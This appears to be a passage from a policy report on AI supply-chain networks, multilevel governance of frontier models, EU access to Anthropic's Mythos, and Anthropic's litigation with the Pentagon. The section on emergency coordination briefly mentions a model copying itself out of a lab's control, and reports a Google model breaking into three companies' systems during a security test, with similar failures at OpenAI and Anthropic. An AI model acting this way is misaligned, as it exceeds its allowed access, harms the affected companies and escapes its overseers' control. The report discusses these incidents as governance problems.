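| Company | Degree | Betweenness (maximum 1) | Organisations up to two steps downstream |
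|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,345 | 0.163 | 1,773 |
| Nvidia | 1,163 | 0.120 | 1,817 |
| Microsoft | 1,031 | 0.115 | 1,737 |
| OpenAI | 981 | 0.086 | 1,569 |
| Anthropic | 771 | 0.071 | 1,598 |
| Amazon | 522 | 0.040 | 1,660 |

Amazon has far fewer ties than OpenAI but reaches more organisations downstream, meaning those it supplies or funds directly or through one other organisation.

SpringRank, which scores how far up the supply chain an organisation sits, produces a completely different order. The chipmaker TSMC comes first at 1.60, followed by the chip company Groq and the cloud company Crusoe. TSMC is not among the fifteen organisations with the highest degree, because a foundry can become indispensable with only a few large customers. US federal agencies are near the bottom at −0.70 because this ranking uses only provision ties, in which they mostly appear as buyers. The score does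 not reflect other kinds of influence, such as when the Commerce Department had Fable 5 taken offline within hours.

### Concentration, communities and circular ties

Among 3,677 companies with established ties, the top 10 percent hold 80 percent of the ties. The concentration index H is 0.020 for the whole network, the same as if 51 companies held equal shares of the ties. It is higher for models, at 0.036, and highest for computing and hardware, at 0.054, which is equivalent to about 18 companies with equal shares. All these figures are based on the number of ties, so a $100 billion lease counts no more than a small software licence. Cen and colleagues expect that measuring by revenue would show more concentration.

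The researchers also conclude that concentration rose between December 2022 and June 2026, but the evidence is mixed. The share of the top 10 percent and the Gini coefficient both fell in the first year and then mostly rose. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all companies have equal shares and close to 1 when one has nearly everything. The researchers count a rise in 1/H as further evidence, but 1/H is the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same level of concentration, so a rise means less concentration.

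The Gini coefficient and 1/H can rise together. Suppose a market starts with two companies that each have half of it, and later has four with 24 percent each and sixteen with 0.25 percent each. The Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.76 because of the tiny newcomers, and 1/H rises from 2 to 4.3 because there are now four large companies. The AI network may have changed in a similar way, with more large companies and many more small ones.

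The researchers used an algorithm that groups closely connected organisations into communities. One community includes OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank. Another includes Anthropic, Amazon and US federal agencies, the main parties to the Fable shutdown, and news coverage of that dispute may partly explain why they were grouped together. About 55 percent of ties cross between communities, so the boundaries are blurred.

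Cen and colleagues look for chokepoints by counting each organisation's neighbours in other communities. Google has the most, with 574, followed by OpenAI with 496 and Microsoft with 459. In computing and hardware, Nvidia leads with 165, and AMD is second with only 48. The counts indicate whose failure would affect many different groups, but they don't measure how hard each organisation would be to replace. TSMC, for example, ranks only eighth in computing and hardware, with 27.

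Some ties also form circles. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company. G42 is a founding partner of the investment firm MGX, which invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI buys Microsoft's cloud services. This suggests that Microsoft could gain from OpenAI's growth in ways beyond its own shareholding. It does not mean that Microsoft's $1.5 billion came back to it, because the data do not track particular sums of money. Microsoft and OpenAI are also the most persistent pair, with a reported tie in all 48 months.

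### How the starting list affects the ranking

All fifteen organisations with the highest degree were on the researchers' starting list of 36. This is partly because the list includes many of the industry's most important companies, but the search method would also raise their ranking regardless of their importance.

Suppose that every organisation in an industry has exactly ten partners. A researcher looks up the partners of 36 of them and finds ten different partners for each, which makes 360 ties among 396 organisations. On the researcher's map, the 36 have ten ties each and everyone else has one, because the researcher never looked up the others' partners. The 36 are 9 percent of the organisations but have half of all connections when each tie is counted once for each organisation it joins. The industry would look highly concentrated on the map even though all its members were equally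 connected.

Comparisons between companies on the list are safer but still imperfect. The search was capped at 60 results a month for each name, which probably understates the lead of a heavily covered company like OpenAI over a small lab. Google was on the list twice, as Google AI and DeepMind, and the researchers merged the results. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their starting list skews the rankings, and they hope to extend it. Adding TSMC, ASML and the memory makers would be a good way to test how much the rankings change.

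### What a map of public ties leaves out

Private contracts are missing from the map unless somebody reports them, and even when a deal is public, its most important terms are often private. A press release may announce that a lab will use a certain cloud, but it rarely mentions the provider's right to suspend service. Calls to officials are missing too. Without the leaks in June, the map could have shown Amazon as Anthropic's investor and supplier but not as a possible cause of the shutdown.

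The map also doesn't reliably measure how strong a tie is. About 80 percent of the monthly ties are each based on a single document. The Microsoft–OpenAI partnership appeared in 35 documents in April 2026 alone, which shows how newsworthy it was but is little evidence of how much either company needed the other.

A tie also does not show that anyone used it. Some deals in the data were only proposed, such as ByteDance's plan to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if the United States allowed the sale of H200s in China. One entry in the category called "influence" records Microsoft encouraging resellers to renew subscriptions before a price rise, but does not show that any reseller did anything differently.

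### Testing a single deployment decision

The map is more useful for deciding which actors to investigate than for deciding which of them had influence. For that, a researcher has to combine the methods. Suppose that a lab planned on 3 February to open a new model to all paying customers on 1 March, but released it on 29 March to vetted businesses only. A newspaper says that the lab's cloud provider was responsible. A researcher could check the claim in five steps:

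1. Establish what changed, using a plan written before the alleged influence. Here the release date and the users changed.
2. List the possible causes, including failed tests, a rival's launch and requests from officials. A map of ties can suggest suppliers and investors to add.
3. Check whether each actor had leverage at the time, from contracts and the alternatives available.
4. Find evidence that the actor's conduct, or the lab's expectation of it, came before the change and was known to the people who decided.
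5. Estimate what would otherwise have happened, from similar launches.

The evidence needed in steps 3 to 5 differs between actors:

| Actor | Leverage | Connection to the decision | Evidence against influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | A right to refuse or suspend the model, and no other cloud ready in time | A dated request, or minutes in which managers discuss a likely objection | The lab set the same limits on clouds that had not asked for them |
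| Chip supplier | A launch that needed new chips, with no spare capacity to rent | Delivery records and a launch plan revised because of them | The lab had enough chips, or delayed for another reason |
| Standards body | A law, customer or insurer that expects the lab to follow the standard | Release documents that changed to match a clause | The lab already did what the clause requires |

Suppose the researcher finds an email of 10 February in which the provider refuses to host the model unless the lab vets its users. The lab decided to vet them on 14 February. These dates seem to support the newspaper's account, but on 12 February the lab's own testers had reported that the model could write working cyberattacks. The lab had also vetted users for three of its last four models with similar results, without a provider asking. That suggests about a 0.75 chance that it would have vetted users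 anyway. If the request raised the chance to 0.95, Dahl's measure of the provider's power is 0.2, though four earlier models are too few to make that figure reliable. The researcher could say that the provider asked for vetting and may have made it more likely, but not that the provider was responsible.

The delay may have a different cause. Suppose the lab needed chips to serve its customers, and they were due on 20 February but arrived on 25 March. Suppose also that a revised launch plan gives this as the reason for the new date. The supplier then influenced the timing, in the broad sense that the lab would otherwise have launched sooner. To show that the supplier used its leverage deliberately, the researcher would also need evidence that it chose to serve another customer first, since a factory fault would have caused the same delay.

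A standards body might have affected how the lab vetted its users even if it had no part in the decision to vet them. If the lab's identity checks match a published standard, the researcher should compare them with the checks the lab used before the standard existed. If the checks did not change, the lab may have influenced the standard instead.

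## Networks across levels of government

Germany and the EU appear on a map of ties as two points like any others. The map does not show that Germany belongs to the EU, that EU law binds it, or that a German agency and an EU agency may be asking the same company for the same model. Theories of multilevel governance are about relationships like these.

### Two types of multilevel governance

Gary Marks, a political scientist, introduced the term "multi-level governance" in the early 1990s while studying EU spending on poorer regions. Regional officials were negotiating directly with the European Commission instead of leaving it to their national governments. In *Unraveling the Central State, but How?* (2003), he and Liesbet Hooghe described two ways of dividing authority.

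In Type I, a few levels of government each deal with many subjects, and memberships at the same level do not overlap. A resident of Munich belongs to one city, which is in one state, which is in one country. In Type II, each body has one task, memberships overlap and the number of bodies has no fixed limit. A household in California may belong to a school district and to a water district with different boundaries.

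Hooghe and Marks explained both types as ways to limit the cost of coordination. If *n* bodies all affect each other, the number of pairs that may have to negotiate is

*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

Five bodies form 10 pairs, and twenty form 190. Type I keeps the number of bodies small. Type II allows many bodies but gives them such separate tasks that few pairs have anything to negotiate. Frontier models make those tasks hard to separate. In spring 2026, for example, Claude Mythos was a problem for cybersecurity agencies, bank supervisors and AI regulators at once.

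| Body | Task | Membership | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Germany, Bavaria | Many subjects | Each contains the next | I |
| United States, California | Many subjects | One contains the other | I |
| JTC 21, the European AI standards committee | AI standards | National standards bodies, some from outside the EU | II |
| International network of government AI institutes | Methods for testing models | Includes both the EU and France | II, but it cannot bind its members |
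| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Cybersecurity | The EU's member states | Neither fully |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Testing models | Part of a British ministry | Neither fully |
| Project Glasswing | Securing software | Organisations that Anthropic chose | Neither |

ENISA and AISI each have a single task, as Type II bodies do, but they belong to Type I governments. Hooghe and Marks expected Type II bodies to be embedded in Type I systems, so this is not a serious problem for the theory. The AI Act also divides tasks within one system. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, national authorities supervise other AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

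Project Glasswing is harder to fit into Hooghe and Marks's scheme. It has one task and members from many countries, but a private company, Anthropic, decides who joins. The scheme covers jurisdictions, which have authority over their members, whereas Anthropic has customers and partners.

### What the network element adds

Scholars have not settled on one definition of "networked multilevel governance". Marks's early work described policy networks linking officials at several levels, so on his account the word "networked" adds little. In 2000, Christopher Ansell wrote of a "networked polity", in which public and private organisations cooperate across levels. Yannis Papadopoulos used "network and multilevel governance" in 2007 for policymaking that brings together public and non-public actors from different levels. For frontier AI, the definition has to include private actors, because a company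 holds the model that the governments want. It also has to account for hierarchy, because some of those governments can give the company orders.

Networks add routes of influence that a chart of legal authority leaves out. In May 2026 Claudia Plattner, head of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), told German lawmakers that neither EU nor national authorities had tested Mythos. According to Antena 3's *China ar putea dezvolta în secret propriul "Mythos"*, relaying a Politico report, her agency had to rely on its British and American counterparts, which had access. No law puts the BSI above or below either counterpart. Policy-network theory would explain the tie by what each side can offer the other, and multilevel governance adds the question of which government could have cut it off.

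Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with this one:

- Polycentric governance means that many centres make decisions independently of each other. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren used the idea in 1961 for American metropolitan areas, where neighbouring cities compete, sign contracts with each other and take disputes to court. Polycentric governance does not require levels, although it can have them. California and New York passed their AI laws independently of Washington, which CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) calls an unresolved tension between the states and the federal government.
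- A regime complex is a set of partly overlapping institutions on one subject with no clear centre or hierarchy. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, apply the term to AI. They cite a Council of Europe inventory in which international organisations launched 166 AI initiatives from 2015 to 2021, compared with 154 by national authorities. The term describes how institutions and their rules fit together, while a study of networks follows the people and organisations that deal with each other.
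- Orchestration, as Kenneth Abbott and colleagues defined it in 2015, is steering others through willing intermediaries. If the Commission gave money to a nonprofit evaluator and labs chose to let it test their models, the Commission would be orchestrating. The US export order against Fable 5 was not orchestration, because it bound Anthropic directly. A network need not have an orchestrator at all.

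### How Europe negotiated access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. About a week later, Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about it. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that only Germany's BSI confirmed it was talking to Anthropic, and that the BSI had not been able to test the model. AISI, in London, had already tested Mythos and published its assessment.

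European institutions took different positions on access to Claude Mythos. On 21 April Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, called for every institution to get access (Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos*). The Swiss financial regulator FINMA warned that quick and broad access could itself endanger the financial system, because incident-response teams might not cope (Clubic's *Les USA veulent garder la main sur Claude Mythos*). When eurozone finance ministers met on 4 May, Spain's economy minister Carlos Cuerpo wanted the EU to negotiate early access as a bloc (Swissinfo's *El Eurogrupo vigilará el impacto de nuevos modelos de IA como Mythos*).

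The White House was blocking Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to the model, according to Clubic, even though the US National Security Agency was already using it. In April, an unnamed source had expected European banks to get access within days or weeks.

The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times by 7 May. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the issue was whether Anthropic was reducing the risks of its services, not access, according to Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026). Commission officials nevertheless flew to San Francisco later that month to negotiate joining Project Glasswing. In late May Anthropic offered access to ENISA. The agency confirmed the offer but said the two sides were still settling the terms, including how much of EU systems Anthropic could see while ENISA used the model (Mediafax's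 *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*).

On 12 June, the US government barred foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Constantin reported that ENISA lost access. *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, instead describes months of argument over the type and scope of access, which the American restrictions complicated. ENISA probably had no access yet and lost only the prospect of it. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

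| Actor | What it held | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model, and the choice of users | Supply foreigners while a US order forbade it |
| US government | Export-control powers, and a say in Anthropic's plans before it used them | Make ENISA accept Anthropic's terms |
| European Commission | Influence over access to the EU market and, from August, powers to evaluate and fine | Use those powers in the spring |
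| ENISA | A cybersecurity mandate and technical staff | Order a company to provide a model |
| BSI | Expertise, and talks with Anthropic | Test the model |
| European Central Bank | Supervision of the eurozone's largest banks | Require Anthropic to serve them |
| AISI | Test results and a working relationship with Anthropic | Give the model to other governments |

### Why the EU's legal powers were not enough

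The Commission's problem in the spring was partly timing. Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the duties on providers of general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

It was also unclear whether the Act covered Mythos Preview. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), which predates the July amendments, excludes research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, told Politico that the EU was sidelined because Anthropic had not released Mythos on the market. But The Decoder notes that, under EU guidelines, even internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a service in the EU or affects people's rights there. The argument for excluding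 Mythos weakened further in June, when Anthropic publicly released the model behind Mythos 5 as Fable 5.

By August, then, the Commission had a fairly strong claim to examine Mythos 5. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the text of the power it would have used:

1. The AI Office consults the AI Board, on which the member states sit.
2. It needs one of two grounds. Either the information it has already requested is not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or it is investigating systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.
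3. It can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider about tests and safeguards.
4. The Commission requests access, through an API (a connection that lets software use the model) or other means, which can include source code. The request must state its legal basis, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing.
5. The Commission's staff or the independent experts it appoints carry out the evaluation.

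Article 92 gives the Commission power to inspect a model, but many Europeans wanted to use one. It does not help a bank that wants to use Mythos to find vulnerabilities in its own software, and it does not clearly help ENISA unless the Commission appoints ENISA's specialists as its experts. If an American order forbade Anthropic to serve foreigners, an EU request would force the company to break either American or EU law.

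Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* points out that the EU's own guidance on reducing systemic risks also suggests staged access and vetted users. Anthropic was doing roughly this when it left Europe out.

Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra* describes ENISA's access as one of the first uses of a testing power in Article 55. That seems wrong, since Article 55 sets out providers' duties and the testing power is in Article 92. Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and did not mention a formal request. The offer was made in May, more than two months before the powers took effect. The prospect of those powers may have encouraged Anthropic to make the offer, and having them may have helped the Commission settle the terms.

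ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after the model's launch in September, according to Punto Informatico. The law was in force by then and may have helped, but its effect cannot be isolated from this comparison, because OpenAI was a different company with its own reasons to cooperate and no export order had interrupted its talks.

### Government institutes and their network

AISI gained access to Mythos without any power to demand it. Such institutes get early access by agreement. The American one, then called the US AI Safety Institute and now CAISI, set the pattern in August 2024, when it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered major new models before and after release. The lab gives the institute's testers access to an unreleased model, sometimes with weaker safeguards so that they can measure its capabilities. The testers report to the lab, which decides what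 to change and when to launch, and the institute may publish a summary. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The exchange depends on the institute having something to offer. The Decoder reports that AISI had £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and had tested at least 16 models. The EU's AI Office has around 125 staff, so size alone does not explain the difference. Its hiring process takes months and its pay scales are rigid, while AISI can pay above standard rates. Unlike AISI, the AI Office also has a law to enforce. A lab may be more willing to show an unfinished model to an adviser than to an authority that can fine it, though no lab has given this as its reason.

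Even so, a good relationship does not guarantee the next model, since Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of the testing of Mythos 5.1.

In November 2024, government institutes and offices from nine countries and the EU launched an international network in San Francisco. Members share results mainly through joint exercises and published methods. In these exercises, several members run the same tests on the same model, compare their scores and work out why they differ. The first exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone could download, and later ones extended the method to more languages and to agents. The exercises help members test models in similar ways, but the network does not oblige members to share what they learned from a lab in confidence. Membership also did not get the EU access to Mythos in the spring.

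### The case for distributed governance

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), published by the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, argues that loose arrangements like these are better than a central world body. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman, among others, had called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kerry and colleagues reply that AI changes too fast, and its uses are too varied, for any one government or body to manage. They want a "network of networks", with many forums and changing coalitions. Some efforts will duplicate each other, which they consider useful because one can continue if another fails, and governments can see which works best.

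Their model is the internet, which has no central governing body and has worked for decades. They admit that it has also spread harmful information and later needed security repairs. They also cite Metcalfe's law, which relates a network's benefits to the square of its number of connection points.

Metcalfe's law assumes that a network's members have something to pass on. The ten founding members of the institutes' network form 45 pairs. If only two members have tested a new model, 17 of those pairs include a member with first-hand results, and the other 28 can exchange only second-hand information. Redundant connections also don't help when there is only one source. If one internet cable breaks, data can take another route, but in April 2026 every route to Mythos started at Anthropic. Kerry and colleagues expected the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies, yet an ally's government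 restricted Europe's access. Their argument is stronger for jobs that many bodies can do separately, such as developing tests, than for sharing something that one company owns.

Members of a distributed system also need to know what the others will do in an emergency. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind specify the level of risk at which each lab must tighten its own safeguards, but contain little about acting together. For example, they have no explicit plan for a model that copies itself out of a lab's control but then fails to improve itself. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which labs, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file their plans for set scenarios in advance.

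The proposed explanation is that preparation is a public good. Suppose a shared plan costs a lab $10 million and saves eight organisations, including the lab, $3 million each. The plan saves $24 million in total, but a lab that counts only its own $3 million will not pay for it.

Mengesha bases this argument on the policies' content and on experience with nuclear safety and pandemics, not on measurements of how labs behave in an emergency. Recent incidents give it some support. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that a Google model broke into three companies' systems during a security test, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed similar failures. This support would be stronger if the dates showed that Google ran its test after learning of the other labs' failures.

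### Does the theory predict anything?

Critics have long complained that multilevel governance describes the EU without explaining it, an objection Andrew Jordan listed among others in 2001. This is a fair criticism of the typology, since classifying ENISA as a Type II body inside a Type I system does not predict whether it will get access to a model. The claim that networks matter, however, can be tested against simpler explanations of who gets access.

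| What decides access | Evidence for it in the Mythos case | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power over the lab | ENISA got Mythos 5 five weeks after the Commission's powers began | Anthropic made its offer in May, and ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1 |
| Earlier ties with the lab | AISI tested Mythos months before ENISA | AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 either |
| The US government's consent | The White House opposed wider access, and the June order held up the talks | AISI had access while the White House was blocking others |

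Networked multilevel governance would be a weaker explanation if ties did not help predict early access after accounting for legal power, technical skill and American consent. A researcher could test this by comparing institutes with similar powers and skills over many launches. If, to use invented figures, institutes with an earlier agreement got early access to 14 of 20 models and those without one got 13, the ties would explain almost nothing. The multilevel part would fail if a single level of government decided every case. For example, if every foreign body's access followed Washington's wishes, the talks in Brussels and San Francisco would have been only consultation on a decision made in Washington.

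The Mythos case fits the theory moderately well, because no single actor could complete the deal and AISI, the body with the best ties, got the model first. But it is only one case, and AISI's technical skill explains its early access about as well as its ties do. Mythos 5.1 is harder to explain with the theory, because neither ties nor law secured access to it.

### Who has to answer for a decision

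Papadopoulos makes a different criticism, that networks across levels weaken democratic accountability. Mark Bovens (2007) defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may face formal consequences, such as a fine, or informal ones, such as bad publicity.

Papadopoulos argued that elected representatives have little presence in such networks, and that the public can hardly see what happens inside them. Several levels of government share each decision, so it is difficult to tell who made it. Members tend to answer to each other instead of to voters. For instance, an AI institute that runs poor tests may lose the respect of other institutes without any parliament hearing about it.

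Much of this applies to Mythos. In May, thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission demanding a plan against AI hacking. The Commission is accountable to the Parliament, which can question and even dismiss it. But the Commission had not made the decision to keep Mythos from Europe, and the Parliament could not make the White House explain itself.

One reply is that many overlapping forums can do the work of a single strong one. Colin Scott argued in 2000 that when several bodies hold the same actor to account, one can catch what another misses. Suppose that three forums each have a 40 percent chance of noticing a lab's mistake. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one notices is

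1 − (1 − 0.4)³ = 0.78

Now suppose that all three rely on the lab's own report, which mentions the mistake half the time, and that each forum notices 80 percent of the mistakes in the report. Each still has a 40 percent chance overall, but together they reach only

0.5 × (1 − 0.2³) = 0.50

Adding more readers of the same report cannot raise the figure above 0.5, so the reply works only if the forums have their own sources of information. AISI and ENISA add much more when each tests a model directly than when they read the developer's summary.

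The forums also need to be able to act on what they find. AISI can embarrass a lab but has no power to fine it. The Commission does, but it has had trouble hiring people who can test the lab's models. Each could make up for what the other lacks if AISI shared its findings with the Commission, but AISI's agreements with labs may not allow that.

The public sees less than either of them. By October the EU had sent AI companies more than 30 requests for information, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Regnier said the rules had already made companies hand over information, but declined to say what. An EU official, speaking anonymously, admitted the delay over Mythos could happen again. European voters can replace their members of the European Parliament, but they have no vote on who runs Anthropic or the White House.

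## Whether private influence depends on the state

Anthropic could sell Fable 5 to anyone until the Commerce Department ordered it to stop, and it could choose who used Mythos until the White House objected. These episodes suggest that private influence over deployment lasts only as long as the state allows it. On the strongest version of this view, the state affects private decisions even when it does nothing, because the people making them know it could intervene.

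### The shadow of hierarchy

The term "shadow of hierarchy" describes how private parties change their conduct because they know the state could impose a rule or order. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf developed the idea in the 1990s, drawing partly on bargaining inside governments. When two ministries argue over a budget, both know that the cabinet can decide for them, so neither has much reason to hold out for terms the cabinet would never approve. Scharpf thought that companies and associations negotiating under the state's authority were in a similar position.

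Héritier and Lehmkuhl, in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, point out that such a threat is a matter of probability. A company's response depends on how likely legislators are to act and on what they would do. If *p* is the chance of a binding rule, *R* is what the rule would cost the company, and *C* is the cost of a voluntary measure that would remove the threat, the measure is worth taking on these grounds alone when

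C < p × R

If a lab sees a 10 percent chance of a rule that would cost it $400 million, it should be willing to spend up to $40 million to prevent the rule. It would pay for $20 million of voluntary audits but not for $60 million.

If nobody checks, the lab could do better still by promising the audits and not carrying them out. Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert found something similar in European industry. The plastics industry agreed to regulate itself because the European Commission threatened to legislate, and the paper industry did so because the Commission threatened to make existing law stricter. The Commission then did little to monitor either industry. Self-regulation in plastics was ineffective, while the paper industry did better because it had strong market incentives. A threat may therefore persuade an industry to promise self-regulation without making it follow through, and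 commercial incentives can sometimes replace the threat.

### The argument in four steps

The case for treating private influence as dependent on the state runs as follows:

1. Private leverage rests on property and contract law, which the state makes and enforces.
2. The state can override a private refusal.
3. Private actors know this and act in expectation of it.
4. Private influence is therefore borrowed from the state.

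Private influence mostly depends on the state when it comes from property or contract. A cloud provider can threaten to cut off a developer because the law protects the provider's data centres and enforces its contract terms. Influence that comes from skill depends less on the state. METR, for example, has leverage over a lab because it knows how to test models, and it didn't get that knowledge from a statute.

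Even where private influence depends on property law, this is weak evidence that the influence comes from the state. A newspaper needs property law to keep its printing press, but its influence as a critic of the government does not come from the government. Property law also protects large and small AI companies alike, so it cannot explain why some have far more influence than others. The argument depends mostly on the claims that the state can override a company's refusal and that companies behave accordingly.

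### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best available test of whether the state can override a private refusal. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) describes how it began. Anthropic held a $200 million contract and was the first frontier AI company to put models on the military's classified networks. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

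*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank aligned with the administration, makes a serious argument for the Pentagon's position that a military cannot plan around an essential supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. An officer who relies on a model during an operation needs to know beforehand whether it will work.

Officials could respond to the refusal by buying from another supplier, punishing Anthropic, or compelling it to supply Claude on their terms. They did the first two. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic quickly. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the classified networks the same night, and xAI had already agreed to all lawful use. OpenAI said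 that its contract set limits similar to Anthropic's, ruling out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, though its published terms relied heavily on existing law and policy.

On 3 March, Hegseth punished Anthropic by formally determining that it was a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. These restrictions were narrower than the ones Hegseth had announced in February, which barred any company doing business with the military from doing any commercial business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military. If the February announcement had taken effect as written, they would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and Anthropic could have lost most of its computing power.

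Officials raised the possibility of compelling Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to prioritize government orders, but they did not use it. It is unclear whether the act could have given them what they wanted. Anthropic trains some of its restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon needed both the right to use the model and the company's engineers to change it.

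### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the resulting designations in different courts. It won an early ruling from Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco on 26 March. On 8 April, three appeals judges in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while they considered the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes their order, in which they wrote that Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military technology during an active conflict.

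The final rulings also went in opposite directions. On 27 August Judge Lin set aside the designation under the first statute, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She held that this did not describe a company enforcing its contract in good faith. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth by denying it a fair procedure. She doubted that officials really feared sabotage, because they kept negotiating for a contract with Anthropic right after the designation and later discussed using its Mythos model for sensitive work.

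On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. The majority reasoned that Anthropic does this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. The judges accepted that the company probably had noble intentions, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them as saying that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

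According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The majority also read unclear wording in the government's favour because national security was involved. The dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious intent. On the majority's reading, almost any supplier that trains its model to refuse some requests could meet the definition, and every large American lab does so.

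In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

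### What each side obtained

| | What it obtained | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Kept both restrictions; had one designation set aside | A $200 million contract; exclusion from Pentagon work; wary customers |
| Pentagon | Suppliers that accept all lawful use; a ruling that it may exclude Anthropic | Removal of the first frontier model on its classified networks; a ruling that it broke the Constitution |

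The $200 million contract was a small loss, equal to little more than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue of about $16 billion in the first half of 2026. The designation may have cost more. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. The company did not say how many customers had done so.

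The Pentagon's ban also did not cover the rest of the government, and parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's models. The National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, was using Mythos in the spring while the department was removing Claude. In late November, two months after the appeals court's ruling, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5.2 to vetted public agencies through Amazon's government cloud.

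The Pentagon overrode Anthropic only in a limited sense, because it got AI for the uses it wanted but not Claude. Anthropic's refusal clearly affected where Claude was used, but it perhaps had very little effect on what the military could do, since other labs were willing to take its place. If every capable lab had refused the same two uses, the Pentagon would have had to compel one of them or accept their refusal.

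### Review, procurement and the Accord

The claim that companies act because they expect the government to override them is harder to test, since a company that acts before it receives an order may leave nothing to observe. The best evidence comes from government requests that aren't backed by a rule. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy*, published in June 2026, describes an administration that opposed regulation in principle but shaped the industry through purchasing, voluntary frameworks and interventions in particular companies, with few published standards.

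An executive order of 2 June set up one of those frameworks, a voluntary process for the government to review some advanced models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says the review was meant to take place before public release. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week after the order. After the shutdown, however, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 when the government asked.

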